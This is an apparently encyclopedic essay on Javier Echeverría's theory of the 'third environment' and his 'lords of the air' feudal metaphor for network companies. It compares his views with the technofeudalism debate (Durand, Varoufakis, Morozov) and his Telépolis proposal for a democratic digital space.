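# Javier Echeverría's "Los señores del aire" and the theory of the third environment

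## The book and its three environments

The third environment (in Spanish, *tercer entorno*) is a concept in the philosophy of technology. Javier Echeverría, a Spanish philosopher and mathematician, uses the term for the social space that telephones, television, electronic money and computer networks have created alongside two older ones, nature and the city. He explained the idea at length in *Los señores del aire: Telépolis y el Tercer Entorno* (1999). The main title means "The lords of the air" and refers to the large companies that build and run the new space.

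Echeverría earned his mathematics degree and his doctorate in philosophy at the Complutense University of Madrid. According to the biographical note in Echeverría Ezponda (2018), *Valores y era digital*, he held the chair of logic and philosophy of science at the University of the Basque Country from 1986 to 1996, then moved to the CSIC, Spain's national research council. His mathematical training is relevant because his theory is essentially a claim about the shape of social space.

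Echeverría developed the book's ideas in three earlier works. *Telépolis* (1994) presented the new technologies as a city the size of the planet, whose inhabitants deal with one another at a distance. *Cosmopolitas domésticos* (1995) examined the same technologies in the home. *21 tesis sobre el Tercer Entorno, Telépolis y la vida cotidiana* (1998), a congress paper, keeps the household imagery (radios and television screens are windows, telephones are doors, passwords are locks) but places the planet-sized city within a general scheme of three environments. *Los señores del aire* (1999) sets out that scheme in full. It won the Premio Nacional de Ensayo, Spain's national prize for essays, in 2000. Ambrosini (2023), in *Perspectiva Javier Echeverría, desde la tecnociencia a las tecnopersonas*, gives that year, and a journal issue from late 2000 introduces Echeverría as a recent winner.

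### Nature, city, network

The first environment, E1, is the natural one. Human bodies evolved in it, and the range of their senses sets its limits: touch and taste reach a few centimetres, smell some metres, sight and hearing a few kilometres. Clans, huts, spoken language, tools and rites belong to E1. The second environment, E2, is urban. Towns brought markets, workshops, banks, schools, churches, written language and science, and eventually the nation state, which Echeverría takes to be E2's dominant social form. E2 grew over E1 and altered it without abolishing it. The family, for instance, began inside the clan and became a separate unit in the town.

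The *21 tesis* give a forest and a city the same geometry, though they look very different. Both consist of enclosures, such as a body, a house or a country, each with an inside, a boundary and an outside. Echeverría calls this structure their topology. Both also have a metric, a measure of how far apart things are, which is based on closeness in space and time. With few exceptions, people dealt with neighbours and contemporaries.

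The third environment, E3, breaks with both the topology and the metric. Its basic shape is a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. In a graph, it matters whether a path connects two nodes, but not how many kilometres separate them. Lluís Rius Oliva, in *Los señores del aire*, a teaching module on the book for the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, compares this to a metro map, which shows stations and changes of line but omits the ground in between.

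Echeverría grants that television and the internet are media of information and communication, but he thinks this description leaves out most of what people do with them. In *Democracia y sociedad de la información* (2000), a public lecture in San Sebastián, he cites computer viruses, information warfare, linked stock exchanges, electronic commerce and telework, none of which is mainly about telling people things. Someone who sends a virus that wipes a disk in another country has acted in that country, much as a burglar would have. In the *21 tesis*, Echeverría argues that since every city strictly limits freedom of action, networks also need rules for action, which should leave freedom of thought and expression alone. In his view, people who discuss the internet only in terms of free speech confuse the two freedoms.

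Echeverría objected to the phrase "information society" for the same reason. Martin Bangemann, then a European commissioner, had said in 1996 that the information society was changing the social categories of space and time. Echeverría agreed that these were changing but doubted that information was the cause. In the San Sebastián lecture, he argued that the new society is distinctive above all because its members act at a distance, through networks, and not necessarily at the same time. He also had doubts about the term "globalisation". In his *Cooperación universitaria en redes telemáticas*, the third environment can be regional, professional or domestic as easily as worldwide, so an office network with ten users belongs to it as much as a satellite channel does.

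Nobody lives in E3, though. The same article proposes an online hall of residence for Latin American, Spanish and Portuguese students that would have everything a physical one has except bedrooms.

Echeverría's lists of the technologies that make up the third environment differ between texts. The *21 tesis* list five: the telephone, television, electronic money, hypertext and telematics (computers that exchange data over telecommunication lines). The 1999 book, as Rius Oliva summarises it, lists seven: telephone, radio, television, electronic money, telematic networks, multimedia and hypertext. In *Educación y tecnologías telemáticas*, Echeverría (2000) again lists seven, but he combines radio with television, drops hypertext and adds video games and virtual reality.

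The theory selects technologies by what they let people do from a distance, so the list of technologies can change without undermining it. Television fits this criterion poorly. In the article on universities, Echeverría defines interactivity as strict symmetry between senders and receivers, and says that choosing among options does not count. By that standard, a television viewer in 1999 hardly acted at all. Elsewhere he distinguishes passive participation, through radio and television, from the active kind that the internet and video games allow. The claim that the third environment is a space for action therefore fits computer networks and the telephone well, but broadcasting rather badly.

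### The twenty contrasts

The first part of the 1999 book describes twenty properties that distinguish E3 from the other two environments. The table follows Rius Oliva's summary. The first two properties are mathematical, the next ten are physical, and the rest concern perception and knowledge, then society.

| | Natural and urban environments (E1, E2) | Third environment (E3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near | Distant |
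| 2 | Enclosure | Network |
| 3 | Material | Informational |
| 4 | Presence | Representation |
| 5 | Natural | Artificial |
| 6 | Synchronous | Multichronic (live or delayed) |
| 7 | Extension | Compression |
| 8 | Physical movement | Electronic flows |
| 9 | Slow circulation | Fast circulation |
| 10 | Settled on land | Settled in the air |
| 11 | Stable | Unstable |
| 12 | Local | Global |
| 13 | Five senses | Two senses (sight and hearing) |
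| 14 | Internal, natural memory | External, artificial memory |
| 15 | Analogue | Digital |
| 16 | Separate sign systems | Sign systems integrated in digital code |
| 17 | Culturally homogeneous | Culturally heterogeneous |
| 18 | National | Transnational |
| 19 | Self-sufficient | Interdependent |
| 20 | Production | Consumption |

Echeverría's articles from 1998 to 2000 confirm the number twenty and state about half of the pairs in similar terms, including distance, network, representation, multichronic time, global reach and transnationality. The wording of the others is Rius Oliva's. His module contains two errors. His table gives the seventh property as *comprensión* (understanding), while his discussion has *compresión* (compression). He also uses "Telépolis" as a name for the third environment, but Echeverría distinguishes the two. The San Sebastián lecture describes Telépolis as a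 social form that arises within E3, and Echeverría's *Quince propuestas para una política educativa en el tercer entorno* lists establishing Telépolis among the tasks that the book leaves for the future. The second error is understandable because the *21 tesis* often use "Telépolis" where the later texts would use "third environment".

Most of the argument depends on five of the contrasts. The first is distance. To pick fruit, drive a car or hit someone, a person and any tools they use have to be close to the thing they act on, whereas a bank transfer works equally well from the next street and from another continent. Rius Oliva insists that this distance is technological and real, unlike that of gods and angels, for whom he imagines an "environment zero" that he then sets aside.

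To act in a town, people enter an enclosure such as a bank, courtroom or shop, whereas in the network of E3 they need access to a node, whose location hardly matters. Much of the theory's politics follows from this difference, because states govern areas with borders, while money moving between two nodes passes no customs post. Echeverría concluded in 2000 that states control the first two environments well and the third very little.

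Nobody is bodily present in E3, so people act there through representations that someone has to construct beforehand, such as an avatar, a nickname, a card number or a voice on a line. Objects and rooms need representations too. Rius Oliva sees a hopeful possibility in this, that sexism might weaken in a space where relations are not bodily. The contrast supports no more than a possibility, because a name, a photograph or a voice can still carry gender into a network.

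The fourth contrast gave the book its title. Nature and cities rest on the ground, whereas Echeverría calls telecommunication satellites the foundations of the distant city. Signals go from satellites to dishes, then to towers and servers, and from there to the user through waves, optical fibre or copper wire. Two people in adjoining flats need equipment of this kind to talk in E3, although in E2 they could simply cross the landing.

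That apparatus also wears out, which is what the contrast between stable and unstable refers to. A cave stays usable with no upkeep, a skyscraper slowly loses its functions if nobody maintains it, and a satellite lasts only a very short time without constant monitoring. The equipment of E3 goes out of date within a few years, and when the electricity, telephone or payment networks stop, the activity that depends on them stops at once. Unlike nature, which existed before anyone looked after it, E3 exists only as long as somebody keeps renewing it, and whoever renews it has power over everyone who uses it.

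Some of the twenty pairs are less solid. The pair about the senses describes the equipment of the 1990s more than any lasting structure, and Echeverría expected electronic touch to follow. The columns are also less uniform than they look, because E2 falls somewhere between E1 and E3 on two points. Cities are already half artificial, since builders make them from natural materials, and in Rius Oliva's account consumption matters about as much as production in the urban economy.

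### A school in two environments

Rius Oliva says that the properties work in combination and gives a school as an example. A school in E2 is near, enclosed, present, synchronous, analogue and usually monolingual. (He also calls it transnational, surely another slip, since his table lists E2 as national.) Echeverría's article on education adds that the state takes children out of their homes and off the streets for some hours a day and puts them in places made for learning, such as classrooms, playgrounds and libraries. It can do this because it governs a territory, and it may treat a family's failure to send a child as an offence.

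In E3 the desk becomes a screen that a pupil can use at home, at school or anywhere else, so the school day loses its fixed hours. The classroom is a network in which a tutor sets problems, follows the pupils' work remotely and corrects it on their screens. Echeverría preferred a kind of theatre to a videoconference, with teachers and pupils meeting through avatars and learning how to behave in the new space. He also wanted electronic playgrounds, which he thought might be more urgent than virtual university campuses, because children learn to get along with others while they play. He considered most teachers, including himself, functionally illiterate in E3.

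The state guarantees the right to education in E2, but Echeverría could find no body with that authority in E3, which crosses borders. Companies and universities can offer courses there, but offering courses does not secure every child's right to education. This example shows what the theory adds. If E3 were only a better means of communication, moving a school into it would raise questions about equipment and teaching method but would not change who is responsible for the child's schooling.

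### Is a printed book already in E3?

A reader of Homer is thousands of kilometres and well over two thousand years away from the author. Books therefore seem to have long allowed the communication across distance and time that E3 is supposed to have introduced. Rius Oliva treats the book as an exception within E2, and the *21 tesis* list printing, engraving, newspapers, photography and cinema as precedents.

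Judged by the table, a printed book only partly fits E3. It is closer to E3 in that author and reader are distant and do not share a moment, the text stands in for the absent writer, and it stores memory outside anyone's head. But the copy is a material object that someone has to carry to the reader, who must hold it within arm's length. It still works if the publisher closes, and the reader cannot act on the author through it. An electronic book on a seller's servers differs on several of these points. It reaches the reader without anyone carrying a copy, it depends on the network continuing to run, and the seller can alter or withdraw the text after the sale.

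The contrasts are therefore matters of degree, as Rius Oliva says explicitly, and each environment has some of the others' properties in a weaker form. This leaves the theory without a sharp border between environments. Television counts as part of E3 and the book does not, although neither lets its audience reply. Only the other properties (speed, electronic transmission, dependence on equipment that somebody must maintain) distinguish them. An act belongs to E3 when enough of the twenty properties hold strongly enough, but Echeverría gives no rule in his shorter texts for how many that is. Telephone calls and card payments clearly belong to E3 even without such a rule.

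### Castells and Floridi

The sociologist Manuel Castells's better-known concept of a "space of flows" covers some of the same ground. In his trilogy *The Information Age*, which Echeverría read closely and cites often, Castells describes a society organised around flows of capital, information, technology and organisational interaction. Rius Oliva mentions the concept under the eighth contrast, electronic flows, which is roughly where it overlaps with Echeverría's theory. Castells's space of flows includes the cities that serve as its hubs and the places where its managers live and meet, so it spans both E2 and E3. Echeverría starts from the person who acts and asks what shape of space the action needs. A grandmother on the telephone is a full example of E3, but she would be an odd example of the space of flows, which Castells developed largely to explain where economic power lies.

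The philosopher Luciano Floridi's "infosphere" is wider still. It includes all informational entities, their properties, processes and relations, and in its broadest sense it covers the whole of reality, described as information. A forest can belong to the infosphere but not to E3, which people had to build and have to maintain. Echeverría and Lola S. Almendros, his co-author in later work, criticize Floridi for making the information environment look politically neutral. The criticism has some merit, because an environment made of information has no obvious owner, while one made of satellites, servers and contracts has several, which immediately raises the question of who they are. But Floridi has written about the struggle between states and companies over digital sovereignty, so the criticism applies more to his concept than to him.

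### Cables on the ground and phones in the pocket

The phrase "settled in the air" is open to the objection that the third environment depends on physical infrastructure. An essay published by the Transnational Institute describes a comparable new layer of twentieth-century life, which it calls the "third skin", and finds considerable flows of energy and materials behind its supposed immateriality. Submarine cables, not satellites, carry nearly all data traffic between continents today.

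Echeverría accepted that the third environment depends on hardware. The *21 tesis* name silicon, semiconductors and optical fibre as the building materials of the new city, and urge town councils to look after the cables and communication towers on their land. Rius Oliva says that materiality loses importance in E3 without disappearing. This supports the third environment as a concept, since a network can have its own structure whatever hardware it runs on, but it gives less support to the tenth contrast. Cables come ashore and data centres draw power in particular countries, where a state can reach them with a law or a police warrant. The air was a good image for broadcasting, but it makes the new space sound further out of reach of governments than it is.

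The other complaint is that the environments have merged. *21 tesis* dates from a time when people went online by sitting down at a computer. *El paisaje artificial del entorno aumentado* (2019) describes a digital layer tied to physical locations, which turns territory into an "augmented environment". Floridi calls the resulting condition "onlife". Someone who walks through a town using a map on a phone is in the street and in the network at once, and it seems pointless to ask which environment they are in.

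Echeverría can answer this objection because he never described the three environments as separate territories. He wrote in 2000 that E3 lies over E1 and E2, and electronic classrooms over brick ones, just as cities once spread over nature without ending it. The distinction applies to what an action depends on. A door with an electronic lock is a very old kind of enclosure, but it may fail to open because a server abroad is down. Distinguishing the layers explains why someone locked out in this way should call the company instead of a locksmith. However, this answer weakens some of Echeverría's imagery. If E3 is a layer of dependence that runs through ordinary life, the picture of a city that people enter through doors and windows no longer fits very well, since a user who wants to leave may be unable to.

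## Why Echeverría calls network companies feudal lords

The lords of the air are the large transnational electricity, telephone, broadcasting, computing and multimedia companies that build, maintain and renew the third environment. Echeverría defined them this way in *Periodismo electrónico y señores del aire*, an inaugural lecture to media professionals for the 1999–2000 academic year.

In an interview with Porta (2016), Echeverría named Microsoft, Nokia and Ericsson as the lords of 1999. In a later interview with Gutiérrez Cano and Orcasitas Pacheco, *Impact of ICT on society*, he called Google the great lord of the "civil" air and added Facebook, Apple, Twitter, Amazon and Instagram. He said military and financial networks matter more than any of these, though hardly anyone talks about them.

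The changing list shows that the definition is too loose. Echeverría told Porta that Nokia and Ericsson had disappeared, but both left the handset business and went on building mobile networks, so by his definition they are still lords. Yet phone users have no account with Ericsson and accept no terms from it, while Twitter, which laid very little cable, could shut out any of its users. The definition covers the companies that build E3, but the feudal argument applies to the companies that set the terms for users, which are often but not always the same ones.

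### Networks, information and users

According to the lecture, the lords fight one another over at least three things. They want control of the networks, including satellites, telephone lines, hardware and software. They want control of information, the raw material of the new economy. They also want users, who are customers and who generate information whenever they act in E3. Echeverría thought the lords' main aim at the time was to add users, and that they competed or made alliances to do so.

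Echeverría cites the deal between America Online and Time Warner, announced in January 2000, as an example of commerce moving into E3, but it involved all three prizes. AOL brought more than twenty million subscribers, and Time Warner brought cable networks, films and magazines. The two companies separated in 2009, so a lord can lose its position quickly.

Echeverría warned his audience, who worked in the media, that once newspapers reach their readers through private networks, whoever controls the networks has more power over the press than the big media groups ever had. He expected some journalism to serve one lord against another, and a few large news fiefs to offer local outlets protection and material from elsewhere. This is the closest the lecture comes to describing a feudal bargain, in which a weaker party accepts a stronger one's protection.

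The other example is Spain's "digital war" of the late 1990s, when two satellite television platforms fought over subscribers and football rights. The media group Prisa backed one of them. Telefónica, the former telephone monopoly, backed the other with the government's support. Echeverría concluded that public office had become a means of gaining power in E3, and that even the local winners would have to ally with larger transnational companies or submit to them. He counted Martin Bangemann among those who had understood this. In 1999, while still a commissioner, Bangemann announced that he would join Telefónica.

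The conclusion that the state had not lost control of television fits the Spanish case about equally well. The government legislated on decoders and football broadcasts, and companies both weak and strong courted or fought it because its decisions could help or ruin them.

### The argument and its limits

Echeverría does not number his premises, and he leaves the last one mostly unspoken, but the argument needs all four:

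1. Nobody can act in the third environment without the services of the lords of the air.
2. The lords set the terms of those services, and they shape and record what users do.
3. No public authority in the third environment limits the lords.
4. Dependence on a private ruler whom no public authority limits is the core of a feudal relation.

Echeverría therefore calls users vassals, or "televassals". In the lecture, he says that they depend strictly on the lords' services and so lack autonomy in E3. He says the lords control each action and "format" it, as a computer formats a disk before anyone can write on it. In his view, the lords hold power in E3, not states or elected representatives. In *Tecnociencias de la información y participación ciudadana* (2003), he added that E3 had no transnational political power to counterbalance them, except within some local networks.

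In the 2016 interview, Echeverría gives the example of the "I accept" button. Anyone who refuses a social network's terms loses that part of social life. Accepting means signing a contract that the company wrote alone and that nobody reads. From then on, he told Porta, the user belongs to the lord and must follow its rules and keep updating its products.

Unread contracts are common outside E3 too. Few passengers read the conditions on a railway ticket, but a parliament has written passenger law, and a court can enforce it regardless of the ticket's conditions. The "I accept" button is therefore feudal only if no public authority protects the user, and the example alone cannot prove that. A user may be worse off than a vassal in one way, because medieval homage placed duties on both parties, whereas terms of service commonly let the company change what it offers.

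Echeverría limits the comparison himself, saying that the lords of the air are not lords "of gallows and knife", a Spanish expression for lords who could put their subjects to death. He calls the medieval language a metaphor, and he closes the lecture by saying that the hypothesis of the third environment may be false, or at least inexact. By 2016 he was less cautious, still upholding the feudal metaphor "radically" and saying that marking people's minds was much more serious than branding them with a hot iron, as feudal lords had done. That is hard to accept, because peasants were kept on the land by violence, while users can close their accounts without fear of it.

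### Switching, state monopolies and free software

Someone who dislikes an email provider can switch to another in an afternoon, but Echeverría's argument still holds because that person needs some provider. He also accepts that people have several lords at once, and told Porta that being Facebook's subject does not stop anyone from being Google's. Medieval vassals often held land from more than one lord, so "televassal" can describe such users. His later word "technoserf" fits them badly, since a serf could not simply leave.

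A more awkward problem for the feudal comparison is that Marx described the wage worker under capitalism as free to choose a master but not free to do without one. The comparison is strongest where people lose the most by leaving. A person who quits a social network loses touch with everyone who stays, whereas a person who changes telephone company and keeps the same number loses almost nothing. Dependence on a particular lord therefore varies, but the lecture treats it as total.

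Echeverría does not consider a state-owned telephone monopoly feudal, because a public authority owns it, even though its customers cannot go elsewhere and it too sets the terms and keeps records of calls. If dependence were enough to make a company feudal, this would be the clearest case. But public ownership protects customers only if the authority answers to them. Spain's telephone monopoly operated for decades under Franco, and its customers had no more say in running it than Facebook's users have in running Facebook. Echeverría's premise should therefore require that the public authority be accountable. His remarks on television support this, since he notes that the end of state broadcasting monopolies let viewers choose between channels but still gave them no direct part in the medium.

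Echeverría himself considers free software as a counterexample. Linux, which the lecture calls "plataforma Linus", is an operating system that anyone may use, copy and change. He says that such electronic communes usually end up inside a lord's domain or become lords themselves. Some zones stay free for a while under what he calls an electronic *fuero*, the word for the charters that gave medieval Spanish towns their privileges. In his view, these zones "complement" the neofeudal structure perfectly rather than contradict it.

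This reply makes the thesis too hard to refute. A community confirms the thesis if a company absorbs it or if it grows powerful. If staying small and free also confirms the thesis, nothing a community does could count against it. Echeverría allows exceptions to the general rule but does not say how many would disprove it. He is more open in the 2003 article, where Linux is an alternative to the lords' power, its future is unpredictable, and its existence shows that people could organise E3 on other principles.

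The history of Linux partly supports both versions. Linux now runs most of the world's servers and, inside Android, most of its phones. Large technology companies pay many of the programmers who maintain it. Anyone can still inspect and alter the code, and free software has weakened the lords' control over tools. But it has done little to reduce people's dependence on services. For example, nobody outside Google can alter the search engine that Google runs on Linux.

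The claim that free communities complement the lords would be easier to test if it came with a mechanism. Linux, for example, saves the companies the cost of writing an operating system. A free community that gives the lords no such benefit should count as an exception. The thesis as a whole would be hard to defend if most activity in E3 took place, for many years, on services whose rules came from the users or an elected body, or if users moved so easily that companies had to offer better terms to keep them. Email, unlike social networks, comes fairly close to the second condition because its open standards let anyone run a server and write to everyone else.

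### Durand and Varoufakis: rule or profit?

Other writers have since described digital companies as feudal, often in a different sense from Echeverría's. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), Morozov distinguished two meanings of the word. For Marxists, feudalism is above all an economic system. Peasants have their own tools and access to land, and the lord uses force, or the threat of it, to take part of what they produce. Under capitalism, workers without land or tools have to sell their labour to live, so employers seldom need force. Most non-Marxist historians treat feudalism as a political system of private power and personal dependence, and contrast it with a state under law, whose citizens have rights.

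Echeverría uses "feudal" in the political sense. He contrasts the televassal with the citizen, and in 2016 he complained that Facebook and Twitter have boards of directors but no parliament.

The French economist Cédric Durand wrote the first book-length economic version, *Techno-féodalisme* (2020). It identifies four kinds of rent, meaning income from controlling something others need. In Morozov's summary, companies draw rent from patents and copyrights, from infrastructure that a whole supply chain has to use, from data that only they hold, and from how easily they can expand assets such as software. Durand's reply to Morozov, *Scouting capital's frontiers* (2022), takes its definition of feudalism from the medievalist Guy Bois, who combines small-scale individual production with a levy that the lord can collect because he has political power.

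Durand accepts that the first part has no modern counterpart, since production now depends more than ever on cooperation between strangers. But he thinks the levy has returned. Platforms make money by coordinating what other people do, and he compares this income to a road toll. In an interview with Velásquez (2025), he suggested turning the big technology companies into public monopolies. Users would still depend on them just as much, like telephone customers in the past, but the money would go to the public.

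Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, goes further in *Technofeudalism* (2023). He explains the theory in New Left Review's *Quantity to Quality*. Older capital, from fishing rods to steam engines, was used to produce goods, while "cloud capital", such as Amazon's recommendation system, is used to change behaviour. Users build it up without pay each time they post, search or write a review, so he calls them "cloud serfs". He considers Amazon's site a fief rather than a market because one owner controls it and can take up to 40% of the price of a product sold there. He thinks that this "cloud rent" has replaced profit as the main source of wealth, and that capitalism has therefore ended.

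Echeverría partly agrees with Varoufakis. He told Gutiérrez Cano and Orcasitas Pacheco that 2.3 billion people were working for Facebook without pay. But he called this a new kind of capitalism, while Varoufakis sees it as capitalism's successor.

Calling a large rent feudal does not explain much. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review essay in American Affairs, complains that Varoufakis says little about feudalism beyond the claim that rent now exceeds profit. It points out that supermarkets have squeezed their suppliers for decades, and that French farmers were protesting about this in the 1960s. Echeverría's version can answer the supermarket example, because a supermarket, however hard it bargains, does business under laws it did not write. This answer again relies on the claim that E3 lacks such laws, and his argument increasingly depends on that claim.

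### Do lords invest?

Morozov objects that the companies behave like ordinary capitalists. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017 and $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people. An idle landlord would have no reason to invest or hire on this scale. Morozov also argues that Google makes a product, which is access to a vast amount of human knowledge. Google gives this away to sell advertisers access to its users' attention. It earns so much partly because it does not pay for the pages it indexes. Spotify, whose business is similar in some ways, has to pay music labels, and it lost $810 million in 2020.

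In his reply, Durand accepts that the companies invest and that they can fall. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook displaced it. He argues that the companies invest to gain control over others, and that this has damaged the wider economy. Over half a century, investment in the rich countries has fallen as a share of output, while profits have become concentrated in a few firms. He leaves open whether capitalism has already given way to something else, which he calls a question of threshold. The political theorist Jodi Dean also answered Morozov, in New Left Review's *Same as It Ever Was*, and defended the feudal comparison as a way to see what capitalism may be turning into. Patelis (2024), in *Have I Got News for You*, criticises both camps and objects that talk of neofeudalism presents Europe's past as the future of the whole world.

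The argument resumed in 2025, when Morozov pointed in *Le Monde diplomatique* to the $320 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year, and to their price wars over AI services. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, Durand (2025) replied that feudal lords also tried to outspend one another, on fortifications and wars. He added that private investment in Europe and the United States had never recovered from its collapse after 2008.

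The fortification comparison has the same fault as Echeverría's remark about Linux. If both idleness and heavy spending count as feudal, we cannot use a company's spending to determine which system the company belongs to. The figures for the whole economy are better evidence, but they may be changing. Another essay in New Left Review reports that investment in AI was the main driver of American growth in 2025. This counts against the claim that the technology companies' spending starves the rest of the economy, though it is only one year of data in a dispute about decades.

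None of this does much harm to Echeverría's argument. He defines the lords as those who build and renew the third environment, so he would expect them to spend heavily and to lose power when they stop. When Porta asked what had changed since 1999, he answered that power had merely moved from some lords to others. The spending exposes a weakness in the metaphor, though, because medieval lords did not make the land they ruled. A company that built its own domain has a better claim to it than a baron had, and can redesign it while people are living there.

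Morozov's objection about the state is more damaging. He says that feudal theories assume weak states whose authority has passed to many private lords, and that they overlook how much American military and surveillance spending helped Silicon Valley. He grants that weaker European and Latin American countries may fit the description better. Echeverría could answer that a government can help a company without limiting it or protecting its users. But a state with that much influence could presumably impose limits. The lords' freedom would then result from a political decision in Washington, and networks' lack of borders would explain less of it than Echeverría thinks.

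Later events have not settled whether technology companies rule governments or governments rule them. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes two readings of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, where the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google stood near the new president: either they had merged economic with political power, or they had come to pay tribute. Durand thinks that private companies are taking over politics in the United States, while in China the Communist Party keeps technology companies under control. Chinese users may have no more freedom than American ones, but by Echeverría's premises they would not be televassals, because "feudal" refers to who governs people in E3, not how harshly.

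The political sense is still used alongside the economic one. La Vie des idées (2026), reviewing a book by the sociologist Dominique Boullier, contrasts the rule of law with platforms' "suzerainty" (the authority of a feudal overlord).

### Neofeudalism and technocapitalism

In the interview where he stood by the feudal metaphor, Echeverría also told Porta that science and technology had created "technocapitalism", which he considered very different from industrial capitalism. Varoufakis would see a conflict between "technocapitalism" and "neofeudalism", since he thinks a feudal system has replaced capitalism. The two labels are compatible in Echeverría's theory if "technocapitalism" describes how the companies make money and "neofeudalism" describes how they govern the people who use their networks.

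Calling the companies both capitalists and lords also addresses a worry of several critics on the left, because it does not excuse capitalism. Morozov fears that attacks on technofeudalism make ordinary capitalism look good by comparison, and the French philosopher Frédéric Lordon thinks they distract from the need to break with capitalism altogether.

Long before the internet, the Pullman company was both a capitalist manufacturer and something like a lord. It made railway carriages near Chicago, and in the 1880s it built a town there for its workers. It owned the houses, shops and church, and it made the rules. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered it to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. After losing the town, the company went on making railway carriages for decades.

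## Telépolis: the proposal for a democratic third environment

The court could make Pullman sell its town because Illinois had authority over both the company and the land. Echeverría found no comparable authority in E3, and he calls the project of creating one Telépolis. For him, a network becomes a city only when it has public places, rights for its users and some way for them to govern it.

In 1998 he was fairly hopeful about this. In the *21 tesis* he called the internet the main street of Telépolis, not yet fully paved, and described arguments over online civil rights as debates that come before a constitution. He wanted no financial, military, religious or state power to rule the city, and he set out three principles for it. Anyone should be free to enter or stay out, wherever they live. Everyone should have an electronic home where they can do as they like, but in the streets their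 dealings with others would require mutual agreement. People should own the representations they produce, such as images of themselves, and nobody should store, alter or pass these on without their consent.

By the time of his lecture to media professionals, Echeverría saw "a clear regression". The project was still alive, but many lords of the air treated E3 purely as a market to conquer. He expected them to hold public authority there themselves at first, or to establish it, as feudal lords had done.

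### Three tasks

Echeverría wanted to civilise, democratise and humanise the third environment. Civilising it mainly means separating intimate, private and public spaces. Democratising it means turning customers into citizens with some say over the people in charge. Humanising it is the vaguest of the three aims. The *Quince propuestas* says mainly that humanising nature and cities took centuries and that many countries have yet to finish. In the lecture, he called democratising and humanising the third environment rather utopian for the time being.

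The third environment must be civilised before it can be democratic. In his San Sebastián lecture of May 2000, Echeverría argued that citizens need an intimate space to form their own judgement of public affairs. The secret ballot and the ban on torture protect that space, because a democratic government judges people's actions, not their intentions. Citizens also need public places, since public opinion cannot form without them.

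In a town, walls do much to separate what is intimate from what is public. A voter draws a curtain, the police usually need a warrant to enter a house, and anyone can stand in the square. The third environment has no walls, so somebody has to create these boundaries. Echeverría complained that the lords of the air recorded telephone calls, card payments and television viewing without distinguishing the intimate from the public.

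The 1998 principle of consent is too weak to fix this, because millions of users consent just by clicking "I accept". The secret ballot is a better model. A voter in a polling station cannot waive its secrecy, so an employer cannot demand proof of how someone voted. If intimacy in E3 matters to democracy in the way Echeverría says, users need some protections that no contract can remove.

### Who would build it

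Echeverría expected users to act first, then the institutions and companies of the second environment, and perhaps a lord of the air with a more open and enlightened outlook. He put his hopes in users because E3 would be nothing without the masses connected to it.

Facebook briefly looked like an enlightened lord. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its terms and promised to respect the result if 30% took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, and most opposed the proposed changes. Facebook made them anyway, including one that abolished the votes. The low turnout is also awkward for Echeverría, since it suggests that few users felt much like citizens.

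His most detailed plan concerns education, and he offers it as a model for the rest of Telépolis. The basic unit is an educational network, local or worldwide, that connects homes as well as schools. Councils with a mixed membership would vet its programmes, websites and games. Training would start with teachers and parents, because equipment is of little use to people who cannot operate it. Children would learn mainly by doing, and adults would keep returning for training because skills in E3 go out of date quickly. For old people, he proposed starting with television and the telephone, which they already knew. He suggested, purely as an illustration, giving each of the three environments a third of school time.

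The fourteenth proposal, the most interesting politically, would make the networks public spaces even if a private company managed them, and would require them to protect pupils' confidentiality and prevent interference from other networks. Whether a place in E3 is public therefore depends on the rules that apply there, regardless of who owns the servers.

Echeverría supports the plan with two rights that he derives from the right to education: universal access to the places where people learn in E3, and training to act there competently. He thought being unable to act in E3 would become a worse social handicap than illiteracy had been in towns.

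Echeverría was less clear about whether attendance at online schools would be compulsory. The *21 tesis* propose compulsory schools, while the fifteen proposals describe a voluntary education. Only a public authority could compel attendance, but a voluntary system would probably reach the families who need it least. Without a public system, Echeverría imagined, each large company might run its own schools, as medieval dukes and counts did, and teach in its own computer language.

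### Why voting comes later

Many enthusiasts in 2000 expected electronic voting to bring direct democracy. Echeverría (2000), in *Democratizar la sociedad de la información*, replied that dictatorships hold elections too. A vote is democratic only if certain conditions already hold, and he names five:

1. Civil power ranks above other kinds of power, such as economic power.
2. The executive, the legislature and the judiciary are separate.
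3. These three powers have a territorial organisation, which settles whose laws and courts apply.
4. Everyone has access to the space in which political life takes place.
5. Everyone has the education to act there as a citizen.

E3 met none of them. Companies set the rules, and governments that wanted order on the internet talked about cyberpolice but never about judges or a parliament.

The third condition cannot be right as it stands. Echeverría himself says that democracy in E3 would need a different kind of organisation. A democracy needs a settled answer to who decides a given case, and territory is only the usual way of providing one.

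Echeverría's own example of the "I love you" virus shows that national parliaments can still fill part of the legal gap in the third environment. The virus spread from the Philippines in May 2000 and destroyed files around the world. Echeverría asked where the crime had taken place and who should try it. Philippine prosecutors had to drop the case because the country had no law against what the suspect had done, but its congress passed one within six weeks of the attack.

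By 2003, Echeverría noted, people were already voting electronically, by telephone, for singers on television. Private companies ran these votes without an electoral roll or secrecy and earned money from each call. The "true" electronic vote, he wrote, would choose the people who hold power in E3. In his more modest version, users elect representatives who do not take the decisions but act as a check on the lords, like a House of Commons facing a House of Lords.

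### Citizens without a territory

Such a vote requires a way to decide who can take part. According to Echeverría, people belong to a society in E1 by birth and in E2 by residence. In E3, they belong by being connected or, as he put it in 2003, by taking part in what goes on there.

Echeverría himself saw many of the difficulties. One person can have several accounts. Companies issue the identities and keep their customer lists secret, so nobody has a general electoral roll. Electoral districts fit inside provinces, and provinces inside countries, but networks overlap, and someone who uses five of them should presumably vote in all five. Users would then elect the directors of telephone and credit card companies, which he considered unthinkable at the time.

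Basing citizenship on connection would also let a company take away someone's vote by closing their account. The right of access would therefore have to bind companies before anyone could hold an election. People who never go online would have no vote, even though online activity can affect them, as when a shopkeeper without a computer loses customers to an online store.

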